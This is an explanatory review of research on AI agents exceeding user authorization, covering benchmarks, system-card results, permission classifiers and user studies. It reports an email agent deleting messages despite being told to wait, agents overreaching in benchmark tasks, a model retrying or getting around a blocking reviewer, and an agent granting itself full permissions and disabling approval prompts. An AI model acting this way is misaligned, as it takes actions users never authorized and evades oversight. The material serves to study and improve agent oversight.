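In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a user's own computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The agent deleted more than 200 messages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue's instant messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

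Yue had used the same setup on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, and she called the accident a "rookie mistake" in a post that Goldman (2026) covered for *Fortune*. Her real inbox was larger, and according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent failed during compaction, when a program replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the summary omits an instruction to wait, the model no longer receives it. Yue's instruction was only in the conversation, and the software did not require her approval before deleting emails.

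### How often agents exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorization. They developed 44 documented cases of overreach into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and at least one action that the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block the unauthorized action, but the agent never needs it to finish the task.

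Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. Everyday rates are probably lower, because every task is based on a known failure and puts some pressure on the agent to repeat it. But the count includes only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any other overreach.

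More reasoning made almost no difference to the rate of overreach, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The agents also didn't reliably hold back when overreach would do damage. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm, they took it 17.9% of the time when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They overreached more under ordinary pressures, such as problems that came up during the task, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6% in 87 pairs). An agent that has learned to resist attacks may therefore still exceed its authorization in ordinary work.

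The agents could put questions to a simulated user at any time. They did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The overreach rate was 14.0% in runs with a question and 21.6% in the others. It is tempting to conclude that asking prevents overreach, but the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mainly on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. An invented example shows how this could produce nearly the same figures:

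| Limit on the agent's authority | Share of tasks | Agent asks | Agent overreaches, whether or not it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Easy to miss | 50% | 12.5% | 30% |

Here the agent overreaches in 14.0% of the runs where it asks and 22.7% of the runs where it doesn't, even though asking never changes what it does. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower in runs where agents asked. That adjustment can't remove differences between tasks in the same subject area. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs.

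Any real-world effect would also depend on who answers the agent's requests. The simulated user was always available and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. Most people are less available and refuse less consistently.

### Agreement with labels

A designer might train an agent to ask at the right moments by having people label proposed actions "act" or "ask" and rewarding the agent for matching the labels. Pochampally tested how informative such a match is. DelegationBench contains 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. A model that takes these features into account should change its decision within a pair.

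Pochampally also wrote a crude keyword rule after looking at the scenarios. Under this rule, the agent requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts.

| Decision rule | Agreement with the annotators | Pairs in which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 46.3% | 0% |
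| Always ask permission | 47.7% | 0% |
| Keyword rule | 69.1% | 19% |
| Ten language models | 50.6% to 73.4% | 46% to 71% |

The keyword rule agrees with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models do, but it gives the same answer in 39 of the 48 pairs. With a reward of 1 for each match, it would earn an average of 0.69, while GPT-5.6 Sol would earn 0.58. Training on this reward could therefore teach a model to react to alarming words. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. (The pairs are not perfect either. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else.)

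A designer could discourage this shortcut by rewarding the model only when it gets both halves of a pair right. But the labels are uncertain. The three annotators agreed unanimously on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and produced no majority on seven. When Pochampally compared each annotator with the other two, they agreed on 74% to 80% of scenarios. A model that scored far above this range would probably be learning these three students' labeling habits.

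The reward can also penalize caution that the designer wants. When the instruction no longer requested the proposed action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and their majority label was still "act" in eight of the 12 cases. Training on those labels would push the models toward overreach in these cases.

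The format of a question also affects whether a model chooses to act. Pochampally presented the same 48 decisions in five equivalent ways, for example with the options in a different order or as an open question. The share of decisions in which the model chose to act changed by up to 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A reward computed in a single format might therefore teach a model a habit that depends on that format.

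### From judging to acting

Pochampally then turned the 48 scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked less often during these tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed most closely with the annotators, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%.

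A model judging a proposed action sees it next to a list of responses that includes asking permission. A model doing the task has to think of the action on its own, and nothing in the task mentions permission, although the model can always ask a question. Because these conditions changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the drop. But the drop does mean that a designer who rewards good judgments about proposed actions can't assume the agent will ask during a task. Rewarding questions during the task, as in HiL-Bench, avoids that assumption.

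The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100% on a measure that gives equal weight to cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were needless questions. The cases were short and clear-cut, but the results suggest that a developer can make an agent more reliable by writing down when it must ask.

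### Trained confirmation in a released model

OpenAI uses this approach in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy. The policy is part of the deployed agent's instructions and specifies when the model should pause for the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

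OpenAI tested Astra in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often things went wrong for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the written policy.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
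| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written policy more than halved Sol's overall rate. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of Astra's caution doesn't depend on the policy. That caution may come from the confirmation training, but OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the comparison can't separate the causes. The table also doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would do very well in it.

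Astra also responded better to refusals. OpenAI's coding tool can use a second model to review risky commands and block them. After such a block, Sol retried the command or tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in other tests, which placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its written reasoning shows it had recognized the messages as automated. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, which makes its behavior harder to interpret. Even so, a reward for asking would not discourage a model from going ahead after an automated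 message, so the reward has to depend on whether a person with the right to decide said yes.

In a separate simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests, and merge the results under certain conditions. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off its approval prompts. OpenAI presents this as one of a few serious cases. Astra received 34 flags at that severity or higher in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

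### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every command and file edit by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In March 2026, the company introduced auto mode as an alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that in this mode Claude makes the permission decisions, while safeguards check each action before it runs. By August, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) appeared, the acceptance rate was 97%. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

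A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they read something closely. Many also avoid prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It missed only six of the commands that testers blocked, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

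The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the first section's example, asking can be the best choice only if the approver stops more than one in nine bad actions (about 11%). The testers started above that level and ended well below it. Each unnecessary question may therefore make later, necessary ones less useful. The rewards in the earlier sections left out this effect because each used a fixed penalty for each question.

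People may well be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a practice environment, where nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic commissioned the study and has an interest in showing that auto mode works. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is another correlation, since users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the kind of work they were doing.

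### A classifier in place of the person

In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most approval decisions. A fast first check blocks actions when in doubt, and a slower check reasons about anything the first one stops. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the person.

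On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the whole system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of these cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects. Tu and Tu's penalty for excess authority avoids this problem only because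 each of their tasks comes with its limits already written down.

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in outside content, and none succeeded in auto mode. Both tests covered deliberate attacks, not cases where an overeager agent misreads a vague request.

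An independent stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues came closer to that problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the test, in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode's classifier also skips edits to files inside the project folder by design, because users can review and reverse them with version control. That is reasonable for source code under version control, but less so for a folder that holds the only copy of a file.

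### Rules that users write themselves

Users could decide in advance what an agent may do instead of answering prompts one by one. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people with no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

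One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that a model had decided beforehand needed approval. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
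|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, they had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

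The difference from the group asked about every action remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review did not. It is also unclear why the group that chose when to be asked approved so much more. Its members saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so they may have been more open to such actions. The simulated day also took only about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk.

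In the automated-review group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person, but people still approved 46% of them. A better classifier could not have improved this result unless it could also refuse actions.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user who agrees to buy a lounge pass has authorized the purchase. But many participants also approved actions that, before the simulated day, they had said the assistant should never take. In the group with rules, participants approved 24 of 56 such actions when a prompt appeared. If each approval gave a reward of 1, an agent would receive between 0.40 and 0.67 on average for proposing an overreaching action and nothing for leaving it out, so it would learn to keep proposing them.

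### Which failures users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about agents. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. In 4.2% of them, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked needless questions. In another 7.5%, it did work outside the scope of the task.

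Complaints about unasked actions therefore outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. Under-asking may not be three times as common as over-asking, though, because agents that seldom ask give people few needless questions to complain about, and people tend to post about dramatic failures. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the failures these users had experienced most were not the ones that Reddit users mentioned most.

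The survey is more useful for weighing needless questions against unauthorized actions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave needless questions an average severity of 1.93, among the lowest of the 23 failures. They rated acting without permission as more serious and harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and a severity rating can't be converted directly into a penalty, but the ratings support a low penalty for occasional questions.

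They also point to a bias in user feedback. Users see every needless question immediately but may never discover that an agent deleted a file or widened its own permissions. An agent that learns from user complaints would therefore be penalized for almost every unnecessary question but only some unauthorized actions, which would teach it to ask too little.
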